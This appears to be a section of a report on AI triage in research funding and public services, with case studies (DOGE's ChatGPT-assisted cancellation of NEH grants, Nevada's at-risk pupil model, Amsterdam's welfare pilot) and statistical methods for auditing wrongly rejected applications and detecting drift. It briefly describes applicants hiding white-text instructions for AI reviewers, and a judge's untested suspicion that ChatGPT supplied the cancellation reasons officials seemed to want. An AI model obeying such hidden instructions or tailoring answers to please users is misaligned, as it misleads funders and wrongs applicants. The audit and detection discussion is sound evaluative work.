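The Trump administration created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending. In early April, DOGE officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that supports work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, reconstructed how the officials chose which grants to cancel.

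NEH staff first rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", topics that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE officials with no experience of administering grants, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable".

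Fox gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet and asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and add a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It classified a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not one in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature. McMahon concluded that ethnicity made the difference. A funder could test for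 such inconsistencies by changing one detail of a description and checking whether the answer changes.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Nobody tested this, and the wording of the question alone may explain many of the answers. Most humanities projects involve somebody's culture or identity, so many of them relate "at all" to DEI if nobody defines the term.

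Grants had little protection even when ChatGPT answered that they did not involve DEI. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. According to McMahon, 1,057 grants lost their funding because of a DEI label, so roughly 400 on the lists had no such label. Officials also targeted grants simply because the previous administration had awarded them. Better classification might therefore have saved fewer projects than one would expect from ChatGPT's strange answers.

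NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, noticed some of the errors before most of the notices went out, but he had no power to correct them. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component, though he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent most of the notices the next day in McDonald's name.

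The method became public because grant holders and scholarly associations sued in May 2025. The government first produced 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December the court ruled this record incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets where Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers beside the descriptions. If he had saved only the final list, the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence of how DOGE chose which grants to cancel.

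### What the court decided about the grants

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants, according to Collins (2026), in *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. The law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), adds that she ordered NEH to reinstate the grants and prohibited the government from reallocating the money.

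She gave three grounds. The first was that Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. The second was that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because they penalised projects for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. The third was that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the officials used characteristics such as race, religion and sex as criteria.

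None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes. McMahon thought many of its classifications were incoherent, but held that the deciding issue was the government's deliberate attempt to eliminate grants for ideas it disfavoured. On her reasoning, cancelling grants from a perfectly accurate list of DEI projects would have been just as unlawful. The plaintiffs had also claimed under the Administrative Procedure Act that DOGE cancelled the grants without considering them individually. The quality of the review would have mattered more to that claim, but McMahon did not decide it.

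The ruling therefore contains no error rate. Its examples illustrate the problem but are not a random sample, and without a definition of DEI there are no correct answers to count errors against. The same difficulty would apply to the White House budget office's planned tool for flagging grants unless the office first defined the administration's priorities precisely enough for two people to apply them the same way.

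The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced spending, that it need not subsidise every form of protected speech, and that a new administration may reassess its predecessor's programmes. McMahon accepted that an administration may set new priorities for future awards, but objected to the withdrawal of existing grants for their viewpoint, especially as the law governing NEH directs it to support work on minority and tribal communities. She also rejected the government's arguments that McDonald had made the final decision and that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes.

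The government's defence of the AI matters most for other funders. It argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight relevant parts of the descriptions, and that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's chosen instrument and that the government had made the answers its own by adopting them. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT, so his known override rate, in the terms of the previous section, was zero.

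The lawsuit exposed the method and won the grants back, but it took a year. By the time of the ruling, the grant periods of at least four of the seven individual plaintiffs had already ended. Some plaintiffs had taken leave from their jobs or turned down other work to carry out their projects.

### Nevada's count of at-risk pupils

Nevada gives school districts extra money for pupils it considers at risk. It used to identify them by family income, but in its 2023 education budget it switched to a machine-learning prediction of who will fail to graduate, according to New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024). WestEd (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the new measure, says Nevada was the first US state to use such an indicator in its funding formula.

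The prediction comes from Infinite Campus, a company whose software every Nevada district uses to track attendance, behaviour and grades. Education Week (2024) compares the company's product to the early-warning systems that schools have used for years to identify struggling pupils. When schools use the score that way, a pupil it fails to identify may go without help, but a teacher can still decide to offer it. When the state uses the score to allocate money, the district also loses funding for that pupil, which a teacher cannot restore.

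The model uses 75 factors to give each pupil a score from 50 to 150, with lower scores meaning a higher risk of not graduating. The Nevada Independent reports that the extra funding applies to scores of 72 or lower, or the 20th percentile. According to a second Education Week article (2024), the state collects the scores once a year, and districts receive an additional 35% of the base amount for each qualifying pupil. The cut-off depends on how many pupils the state chooses to fund as well as on how many need help.

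The change was too large to miss. A table from the Nevada Department of Education gives these totals.

| | Income-based measure | 2023–24 scores | 2024–25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils counted as at risk | 271,618 | 97,395 | 94,673 |
| Of these, not already funded at a higher rate | Not given | 63,049 | 60,727 |
| Extra funding | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |

*A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, by Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposed the change, puts the cut in eligible pupils at 75%, based on a slightly different count. That figure is about right, but total funding almost tripled, and the average rose from about $246 per pupil to about $3,100.

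Other objections concerned the model. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the model's inputs include lateness, changes of address and immigrant status. Educate Nevada Now's *Finally, A Review of At-Risk* questions the use of race, ethnicity and gender, and relays school leaders' concern that girls were denied funding when boys with identical risk factors received it. If girls graduate more often than boys with similar records, a model that uses gender will rate girls as less at risk, which could make its predictions more accurate but still be unfair. Feathers filed a public records request, *Nevada Infinite Campus funding and model records*, for the state's contracts with the company and a list of the model's inputs.

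WestEd's *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (2025) is more favourable. It finds that the scores closely align with traditional measures of need, such as whether a pupil has a special education plan or is learning English, and target funding more precisely. It also warns that the scores change every year, which makes budgeting harder. In the state's table, for example, the number of Washoe County pupils who qualified for the extra money fell from 4,912 to 3,147 in one year, and the county's funding fell from $15.4 million to $10.4 million, although the state total rose slightly. The totals don't show whether the county's pupils became less likely to drop out or whether their records or the model changed.

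The Nevada dispute is mainly about whom the state should help, so it does not prove that the model predicts badly. The state could test the predictions by counting how many pupils above the cut-off failed to graduate on time, since it can observe that outcome for every pupil, whatever their score. Checking the predictions for flagged pupils is harder, because the extra money may help a correctly flagged pupil graduate.

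### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam is the clearest example of an operator finding the problem itself. From 2021, the city developed a system called Smart Check to select social assistance applications for further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. A wrong flag therefore exposed an applicant to an unnecessary investigation but did not by itself end the claim.

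The city tested the system for bias before using it on real applicants. It found some, revised the model and ran a live pilot. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The city then scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of the reporting project that followed. The register entry for the pilot had listed equal treatment among the new approach's advantages and cited the city's analysis of characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

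A test on past cases can miss a bias that appears later, for example because the new applicants differ from the old ones. A correction can also move the bias from one group to another. If a system must flag 100 applications and its developers change it to flag 20 fewer from one group, it has to flag 20 more from the others, which may include a group nobody was worried about.

The city's investigators also provided evidence that is missing from grant triage. Their work on flagged applications let the city learn whether a flag was justified and compare the share of unjustified flags for women and men. But the pilot would not have revealed every error, because a problem in an application that Smart Check passed could stay hidden unless someone investigated it for another reason.

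The city had also committed in the register to deciding, at the end of the pilot, whether the new way of working was better for its residents. Without that commitment, it might have been tempted to keep revising the model because it had already spent heavily on the project. It concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective, as MIT Technology Review reports.

Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw made public the details of a failure that the city had already found. According to the Pulitzer Center, which hosts an account of the investigation, the city responded to a public records request by releasing several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The reporters could then examine the failure.

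### Who found the errors

The table compares the three cases.

| | Humanities grants | Nevada schools | Amsterdam welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Labelled grants as DEI, which counted towards cancellation | Predicted which pupils would not graduate, which determined extra funding | Selected applications for investigation |
| What went wrong | Undefined criterion, incoherent reasons, unlawful purpose | Disputed definition of need, contested inputs, unstable funding | Bias, including against women |
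| How long it ran | About three weeks of review before the cancellations | Since the 2023–24 school year | One pilot, in a project begun in 2021 |
| Who noticed | The acting chair saw weak reasons; the plaintiffs uncovered the method | School officials, advocates and a lawmaker | The city |
| How they found out | Reading the stated reasons; documents and testimony from the lawsuit | Fall in eligible pupils; questions about the inputs | Results of the live pilot |

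Amsterdam was the only case in which the operator's own monitoring found the main problem. A lawsuit exposed the method in the humanities case, and people affected by the new funding formula raised most of the objections in Nevada.

As described earlier in this report, the ”la Caixa” Foundation discovered through its shadow run that its AI system would have removed a winning proposal. In the UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, CRANE promised to reassess the applications that AI had rejected, but only after a backlash. With these cases included, the operator's own checks found an error in two cases, and outsiders exposed a problem or forced a review in three. Both operators that found their own errors had compared the system's output with what happened to real applications while they could still abandon the system.

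Staff can also correct individual errors without discovering what causes them. The hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the wrong risk scores, yet the software fault that caused them lasted more than a year. McDonald likewise noticed that some of the reasons for cancelling grants made no sense, but did not learn that ChatGPT had written them. To find a common cause, someone has to collect the overrides and objections and look for a pattern.

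The outsiders in these cases had advantages that rejected research applicants usually lack. The humanities scholars already held grants, so they knew immediately what they had lost, and there were enough of them to sue together. Nevada's districts could compare their budgets with the previous year's. By contrast, an applicant rejected at triage has lost only a small chance of an award.

Five cases are far too few to estimate how often operators find their own errors, and published cases are a biased sample. An operator that finds and fixes a fault may never publish it, whereas journalists and plaintiffs have strong reasons to publicise what they find. Errors that nobody finds are missing altogether. Suppose 100 public systems each contain one serious error. Operators find 40 of them and publish 4, outsiders find 10 and publish them all, and the other 50 remain undiscovered. Outsiders would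 then account for 10 of the 14 published cases (71%), even though operators found four times as many errors.

Errors are also more likely to become public if they are large, sudden or absurd. A newspaper will report that an official cancelled 1,400 grants with help from ChatGPT, or that the software linked a collection of Boston Pops recordings to diversity. The ”la Caixa” shadow run wrongly removed a single proposal, and probably nobody would have noticed that error in live use.

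## How can a funder measure errors among the applications the AI turned away?

To find wrong removals itself, a funder has to give at least some of the flagged applications the full review they would otherwise miss. It can do this for all of them before launch and for a random selection after launch.

### Shadow runs, audit samples and random bypass

In a shadow run, like the one at the ”la Caixa” Foundation in 2022, every application goes through the full review process. If the reviewers and the panel don't see the AI's flags, the funder can use the final decisions to calculate recall and the elusion rate (the share of removed applications that should have stayed). If people will check the flags in live use, they should check them in the shadow run too. But the results describe the system only as it was before launch.

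After launch, the funder can use an audit sample. Once the AI and the checkers have finished, staff use a random number generator to pick some of the removed applications. They delete any sign of the flag and mix these applications with ordinary ones. The usual number of reviewers score each one on the usual form, and it goes to the panel if it scores well enough. The share of the sample that the process would have advanced is an estimate of the elusion rate.

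The sample of applications the AI turned away has to be random. In 2023, the ”la Caixa” checkers sent 35 flagged proposals to peer review, but they chose those proposals because they doubted the flags. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate among the 63 flagged proposals that nobody doubted.

Under random bypass, each flagged application has a known probability, q, of going to peer review, whatever the model or the checkers think of it. An application that succeeds there counts 1/q times in the estimate of wrong flags. If the model flags 100 applications and q is 1/5, about 20 go to review. If one of them reaches the shortlist, it represents itself and four others, so the estimate is five wrong flags out of 100. The funder can vary q between applications, as long as it records each value and never sets one to zero. A success then counts twice if q was 1/2 and ten times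 if q was 1/10.

These estimates are correct on average but vary widely in small funding calls. If five of the 100 flags were wrong, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of those five applications would go through the bypass, and the funder would then estimate that the model had made no mistakes.

Bypassed applications compete for real money, so the panel's verdict on them is a real funding decision, and a good one can win. The bypass also gives every type of application some chance of reaching the panel, which is a condition for statistical corrections for missing outcomes. It also produces peer-review scores for the kinds of proposal the model tends to reject, and the funder can use these in retraining instead of assuming that every rejection was right.

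A funder can use the same applications to evaluate its checkers. Before the checkers start, it randomly selects some of the flagged applications to go to review regardless of what the checkers decide. The checkers then judge every flagged application without knowing which ones were selected. From the reviews, the funder can see how often the model was wrong and how many of those errors the checkers would have caught.

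### The elusion test in litigation

The elusion test comes from American litigation, where each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. Lawyers use search terms or software to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails, then read a random sample of the rejected emails to see what the search missed. The test is common with machine-learning tools, but in *City of Rockford* (2018) a court ordered it for a keyword search, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*.

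In the Indian screening study by Nagarajappa and colleagues, a committee had judged every proposal, so the elusion rate can be calculated without sampling the removed proposals. The language model removed 715 proposals, including 175 that the committee had selected, which is an elusion rate of 24%. The keyword rules removed 589, including 68 that the committee had selected, or 12%. If these proposals are typical of the programme, the 95% intervals are about 21% to 28% for the model and 9% to 14% for the rules, so the difference is not due to chance.

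An elusion rate means little until one compares it with the share of good applications in the whole pool. The Indian committee selected 34% of all proposals, so a system that removed proposals at random would have had an elusion rate of about 34%. The language model's rate was only about a quarter lower than that, and the keyword rules' about two-thirds lower. The same figures also give recall:

recall = 1 − (share removed × elusion rate) ÷ share of good applications in the pool

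For the language model, this is 1 − (0.746 × 0.245) ÷ 0.337, or 46%.

If good applications are rare, even a useless system will have a low elusion rate. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) quotes Herbert Roitblat, an information scientist, on a search in which very few documents were relevant. A random sample before the search contained 2 relevant documents out of 1,507, and a sample of the discarded pile afterwards contained 1 out of 1,065, an elusion rate of 0.09%. Yet Roitblat estimated from the two samples that the search had found only 28% of the relevant documents, and the difference between the samples was not statistically significant. A grant call that funds 5% of applicants has a milder form of this problem. An elusion rate of 2.5% would mean that the removed pile still contained half as many winners as a random pile of the same size.

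Another limit of random sampling is that it is a poor way to find particular errors, though it can estimate how many there are. According to Favro's order in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), one company read a sample of 2,397 documents it had discarded and found two relevant ones (0.08%). The other side then suggested a new search term, which turned up 28 more relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to resolve such disputes, thought this raised questions about the test's reliability. But the sample had covered only about one discarded document in 250, so it would have missed all 28 about nine times out of ten even if the company had done everything right. A funder that suspects its model of undervaluing, say, qualitative research should check the qualitative applications it turned away separately.

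Some courts no longer accept a sample drawn only from the documents the software discarded. In a dispute over insulin prices, described in eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the judge ordered samples from the whole collection. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that this was because people may also have misjudged the documents they did read. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a sample of the software's discards implied that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who read a random sample of all the documents, without knowing how anyone had classified them, put the figure at 64%. The software had discarded nothing relevant, but the human reviewers had wrongly rejected many of the documents it gave them. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the study used 45,004 documents,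 and a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant ones. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, works for an e-discovery firm and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the Redgrave figures support his point.

Funders have less to worry about here because the applications the AI keeps get a full review anyway. But if staff also reject applications at the desk, as UKRI plans to test, an audit of the AI's removals will miss the staff's mistakes. Funders therefore need to take a separate sample from each group of applications that skips full review.

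### The problem of small numbers

Litigators can review large samples, typically 1,000 to 2,400 documents according to Favro, and a lawyer can read most emails quickly. A funder has far fewer applications that the AI turned away, and each one takes several experts to review.

In the ”la Caixa” shadow run, one of the 86 proposals that the system would have removed won a grant, or 1.2%. This count is exact for 2022, but because it is so small, it is only a rough guide to how often the same system would go wrong in other rounds. The 95% interval is 0.03% to 6.3%.

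The upper limit, 6.3%, is the error rate at which a sample of 86 would contain one winner or none only 2.5% of the time. The chance of none is 0.937⁸⁶, or 0.4%, and the chance of exactly one is 86 × 0.063 × 0.937⁸⁵, or 2.1%. The lower limit, 0.03%, is the rate at which the sample would contain at least one winner 2.5% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.0003)⁸⁶ is about 2.5%.

This interval includes 5%, roughly the success rate of the whole call, so this evidence alone can't rule out that the system removed winners as often as a random draw would. A random draw of 86 proposals would contain one winner or none about 7% of the time.

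Counting all 116 flags, including the 30 proposals the checkers rescued, measures the model without its checkers. None of those 30 won, so there is still one winner, and the interval narrows to between 0.02% and 4.7%. This just excludes 5%, but by too little to rely on, especially as the success rate varies from year to year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the rate had recently reached 6.7%.

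An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n audited applications is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Audits, all without an error | Highest plausible elusion rate | Chance of finding no error if 2% of removals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 55% |
| 60 | 5% | 30% |
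| 150 | 2% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |

Estimating a rate takes even more audits than setting an upper limit. If about 2% of removals are wrong and the funder wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, it needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01², or about 750 audits. The ”la Caixa” Foundation removed 78 proposals in 2026, so at that rate it would have to audit every removal for almost ten years.

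A funder can audit fewer removals if it only wants to know about a single round. Suppose it audits 30 of 78 removals and finds no errors. At most five of the 78 are likely to be wrong, or about 6%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% for future rounds. If the funder audits all 78, there is no sampling error.

Roitblat recommends using the elusion test as a pass-or-fail check. The tester sets a maximum acceptable rate, calculates the sample size, and passes the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. For a maximum of 5%, a funder would need 59 audits. The check is simple, but many good systems would fail it. A system with a true error rate of 1% would produce at least one error in 59 audits 45% of the time. e-Discovery Team avoided some of these failures by applying the zero rule only to highly relevant documents. A funder could likewise investigate if the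 audits find even one rejected application that would have won funding, but allow a few that would only have reached the shortlist.

### Getting more from few cases

The easiest improvement is to count an outcome more common than winning, such as reaching the interviews. In a call the size of the shadow run, about 15% of proposals reach interviews, but only one of the 86 is known to have done so. The interval still ends at 6.3%, well below 15%, so by this measure the system clearly did better than a random draw.

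The peer-review score is an even more common endpoint. A flag was wrong by the system's own standard if reviewers score the audited proposal above the models' bottom class, even if the proposal would never have won. In 2023, that class covered scores below 5.54. But a common endpoint can miss the most important errors, because a system might remove few middling proposals but a large share of the rare, unusual ones that would have won.

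Funders can also pool audits across years. Thirty audits a year give 150 in five years, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 2% if none finds an error. But the "la Caixa" Foundation retrains its models annually, so its five-year figure would average five versions of the system and might hide one with a high error rate. Pooling across funders can likewise hide one funder's high rate. If five funders each audit 60 removals, and four find no errors while the last finds five, the pooled rate is 1.7% but the last funder's rate is 8.3%. Funders that pool results should also publish their separate counts.

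A funder can also audit more heavily near the cut-off, where the model's decisions were least certain. Suppose a model removes 80 applications, 20 of them by a narrow margin. Four of those 20 and one of the other 60 should have stayed. The funder audits 15 from each group. To correct for the uneven sampling, each error found in the narrow group counts 20/15 times and each error found in the other group counts 60/15 times. The estimated number of errors would typically be off by about 2.0, compared with 2.8 for 30 audits drawn evenly from all 80. An even draw would need about 43 audits to be as accurate.

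Concentrating the audit near the cut-off works only if errors cluster there. All three models in the “la Caixa” system had put the winner it flagged in the bottom class, so that application was not an obvious borderline case. A model can make a wrong prediction with high confidence when a project is unlike any in its training data, so the funder still has to audit some of the removals made with the highest confidence.

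### Prediction-powered inference

A more elaborate method uses AI predictions to stretch a small audit. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for situations where a researcher has a few reliable labels and many cases with only a prediction. For a funder, the labels are the audit verdicts (1 if the application should have stayed, 0 if not), and the predictions are a model's estimates of the same thing for every removed application. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula in a form that amounts to this:

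estimated elusion rate = λ × G₁ + (Y − λ × G₂)

Y is the share of audited applications that should have stayed. G₁ is the average prediction for the unaudited applications, G₂ is the average prediction for the audited ones, and λ is the weight given to the predictions. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the first term uses the predictions for the many unlabelled cases, and the second uses the labels to correct the bias in those predictions.

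Suppose the funder audits 30 of 80 removals and finds that 10% should have stayed. The model predicted an average of 12% for those 30 and 16% for the other 50. With λ at 1, the estimate is 16% + (10% − 12%), or 14%. The formula raises the estimate above 10% because the audited applications, by chance, had lower predictions than the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 12%. With λ at 0, the predictions have no effect and the estimate is the audit's 10%.

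The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased, so the method is safer than relying on a second model alone. A well-chosen λ also guarantees that the estimate is at least as precise as one from the audit alone.

The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions match the verdicts. If their correlation is ρ, and the funder audits L applications and leaves U unaudited, the best λ cuts the variance by ρ² × U/(U + L). In the British test, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. At that level, the method would cut the variance by about 4% in this example, so 30 audits would give the precision of about 31. Even with a correlation of 0.6, they would give the precision of only about 39. The method works best when predictions are good and there are many unaudited cases, and a single round of grant triage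 meets neither condition.

Rare errors also make the method's intervals unreliable in a small audit. *PERRY* notes that the intervals are valid because the estimate approaches a bell curve as the data grow, and thirty audits with one error or none are far too few for that. The funder also shouldn't use a prediction model that has learned from the audited verdicts, because its predictions would look more accurate on those applications than they are on the rest.

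### What lotteries and cut-offs can add

An audit shows how many of the removed applications reviewers would have advanced, but not what those projects would have achieved. A funder can learn something about that by comparing applicants who got money with similar ones who did not.

A lottery gives the fairest comparison. If the funder draws lots among applications of similar merit, only luck separates the winners from the losers, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the grant. The funder can compare publications, patents or careers, provided it follows the losers as closely as the winners.

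To learn about triage errors, a funder that awards grants by lottery has to include some applications that the AI flagged for removal, because a lottery among only the applications the AI kept provides no evidence about those it removed. The funder could then compare the results of funded projects that the AI would have removed with those of funded projects it would have kept.

Such a comparison would be slow and expensive. Suppose half of ordinary projects meet some standard of success, but only 30% of flagged projects do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a funder would need about 93 projects in each group. A foundation that funded two flagged projects a year by lottery would take more than four decades to fund that many, at up to €500,000 for each single-institution grant in the Health Research Call. Several large funders might be able to run the comparison together.

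In random bypass, a proposal picked by the draw gets a peer review, and reviewers can still reject it if it is weak. The ”la Caixa” Foundation's objection to a lottery, that it might fund immature projects, therefore does not apply.

Cut-off comparisons cost much less because they use decisions the funder has already made. Applicants just above and just below a funding line are often nearly equal in merit, but only those above it get the money. A jump in later results at the line is therefore probably an effect of the grant. The method works only if scores decide who gets funded and nobody adjusts a score to push a favourite over the line. In the Health Research Call, scores decide only who gets an interview. In each of its five fields, the foundation could compare the three proposals just above the line with the three just below it, giving 15 in each group a year, but this would measure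 the effect of getting an interview rather than a grant.

These comparisons apply to applications near the line, while triage removes applications that the model predicts will fall far below it. They can help estimate how much harm a wrong rejection does, but not how many there are. If applicants just below the line do almost as well as those just above it, perhaps because they find money elsewhere, then losing a borderline proposal does little harm to science, though it may still harm the applicant.

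Applications near the AI's own cut-off are more useful for counting errors. Those it barely kept get full reviews, so their success rate roughly indicates, without extra reviews, how those it barely removed would have done. For example, the proposals that only one or two of the ”la Caixa” models flagged in 2023 did poorly. This evidence is weaker for an unusual project, because the barely kept applications may resemble most of the removed ones but not that project.

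### Cost

Auditing uses up some of the reviewers' time that triage saves. In 2023, removing 63 proposals saved the “la Caixa” reviewers 189 reviews, at three per proposal. Auditing 30 of those proposals would have taken 90 reviews, almost half the saving. Many of the foundation's checkers already doubted that triage was worthwhile in a call of this size, and the added work of auditing strengthens their case.

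The financial cost is easier to defend. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues estimate that the whole selection process costs about 3% of the programme's funding, which was just over €25 million in 2023. That is roughly €1,500 for each of the 493 proposals, so 30 audits would cost about €45,000, less than a tenth of a €500,000 grant. The actual cost would probably be lower, since few audited proposals would reach the interviews.

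Auditing uses up a smaller share of the saving from triage in larger calls, because an audit's precision depends mostly on how many applications are audited and hardly at all on how many the AI turned away. Sixty audits would cancel most of the saving from 78 removals but only 6% of the saving from 1,000. A small funder that lacks the resources to check its triage has a good reason not to use triage.

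### Fairness to applicants

Random bypass treats similar applicants differently, since one flagged proposal gets a review and another does not. But compared with triage without a bypass, it leaves only those applicants worse off who lose a place to a bypassed proposal that beat them on merit. If the funder uses a single q, all flagged applicants have the same chance of review. Sampling by closeness to the cut-off gives them unequal chances, and the funder should explain why in the rules of the call.

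When an audit shows that the funder should have kept a proposal, the funder has to decide what it owes the applicant. If the money has already gone, it can't correct the mistake in that round. In the *Deal Genius* litigation, the company had to hand over any relevant document that turned up in its sample. A funder can do the equivalent by auditing during the round and letting wrongly removed proposals compete. If it has to audit later, it could keep some money back or invite the applicant straight to the next round's peer review. The ”la Caixa” Foundation should also lift the one-year ban that its current rules impose after a removal.

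### Noisy audit reviews

Reviewers disagree so much that an audit verdict may be wrong. The litigation test has the same problem. e-Discovery Team cites a study in which human reviewers agreed only 28% of the time on average. It also cites a calculation that, with reviewers that inconsistent, nobody can reliably measure a recall above 44%.

Reviewers' mistakes distort an audit most when true errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of the proposals the AI removed deserved to stay, and that reviewers advance 70% of deserving proposals and 5% of undeserving ones. The audit would show an error rate of 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 5%, or 6.3%, about three times the true rate. A funder could correct for this if it knew how often its reviewers err, but a small mistake about this can change the result a lot. If it believed that reviewers advance 4% of undeserving proposals instead of 5%, its corrected rate would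 be 3.5% instead of 2%.

For many purposes the funder doesn't need the correction, because the AI's decisions are being compared with what the full process would have decided, including its luck. Applicants removed by triage lose their chance in that imperfect process. An audit that copies the process measures the lost chance without bias, but only if the reviewers don't know which proposals the AI removed. Forrest lists that knowledge among the possible causes of misleading validation results in litigation, and a grant reviewer who had it might look for reasons to agree with the AI's decision.

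A funder can compare the audited removals with the proposals the AI kept, because the same reviewers score both in the same round. If 15% of the kept proposals reach the shortlist and only 6% of the audited removals do, the removals are clearly weaker as a group, provided the sample is large enough. If the two shares are about equal, triage is no better than a random draw, however noisy the reviews are.

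## How can a funder tell that a system has changed since it was tested?

Audits take months, during which the system may get worse, and in a small call they measure the error rate only roughly. Drift is a change in the applications, the criteria or the model after testing that alters how well the system performs. A funder can look for signs of drift without paying for new reviews, and often before acting on any flags.

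### What changes between calls

The best-documented change is in the applications. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated how much of each abstract a language model had modified. They studied all public awards from NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), along with confidential proposals, including rejected ones, that two large American universities had sent to these agencies. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many abstracts showed almost none, while a second group clustered at around 10% to 15% of sentences.

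Abstracts with more AI use were also closer to what the agency had funded the year before, even when Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher. Awards with high AI use ranked lower for distinctiveness than those with low use, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. Having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 barely changed their distinctiveness. This suggests that the ideas are converging as well as the wording, although the study cannot show that AI caused the convergence.

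A triage model that learned from past results might flag fewer of these proposals whether or not they were better. The share of proposals that the "la Caixa" Foundation removes has fallen since 2023, which fits this explanation but also several others. Human reviewers' decisions may be shifting too. At NIH, high AI use was associated with a funding probability about four percentage points higher, but at NSF there was no clear association.

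Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 54% at UKRI and 27% at NIH. At NSF, the rise was large in computing and the physical sciences and small in the geosciences and social sciences, so a triage model's flag rate could shift in some fields but not others.

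Counting words that suggest AI use is a poor way to monitor drift. Their frequency has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI, and Naser cannot tell whether researchers are using AI less, newer models write differently or applicants have learned to avoid these words. Qian and colleagues' estimates may have a similar weakness, because their detector was trained on text rewritten by GPT-3.5.

Applicants may also deliberately tailor their applications to the model, which Thelwall and colleagues list among the risks of using AI scores. One crude method is to hide an instruction in white text on a white page, which a reviewer cannot see but the software extracts with the rest. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* of such text in papers submitted for peer review, and notes that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now treats the practice as research misconduct.

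Funders cause some drift themselves when they add a field, redesign the form or change the criteria. A model trained on past decisions will keep applying the old preferences until somebody retrains it.

The last source of change is the company that runs the model. Many organisations reach a language model through an API, an interface that sends text to a company's computers and returns the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers monitored 189 API connections for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per connection per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a funder would have a 58% chance of at least one between two annual funding calls. But the rate ranged from 2.2 a year at one company to none at OpenAI, where the researchers monitored 19 connections.

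Almost all the suspected changes (34 of 37) affected open-weight models. A funder can keep its own copy of such a model unchanged, but it doesn't have that control over a copy it rents from a hosting company. Two of the companies told the researchers they could not share details of the suspected changes.

| Source of drift | Most useful check |
|---|---|
| Applications written with AI | Score distributions and flag rates by field, while scores on a fixed set of old applications stay the same |
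| Writing for the model, hidden instructions | Comparing the extracted text with the visible page; planting instructions in test copies |
| New criteria or fields | Flag rates by field; new human verdicts on a few old applications |
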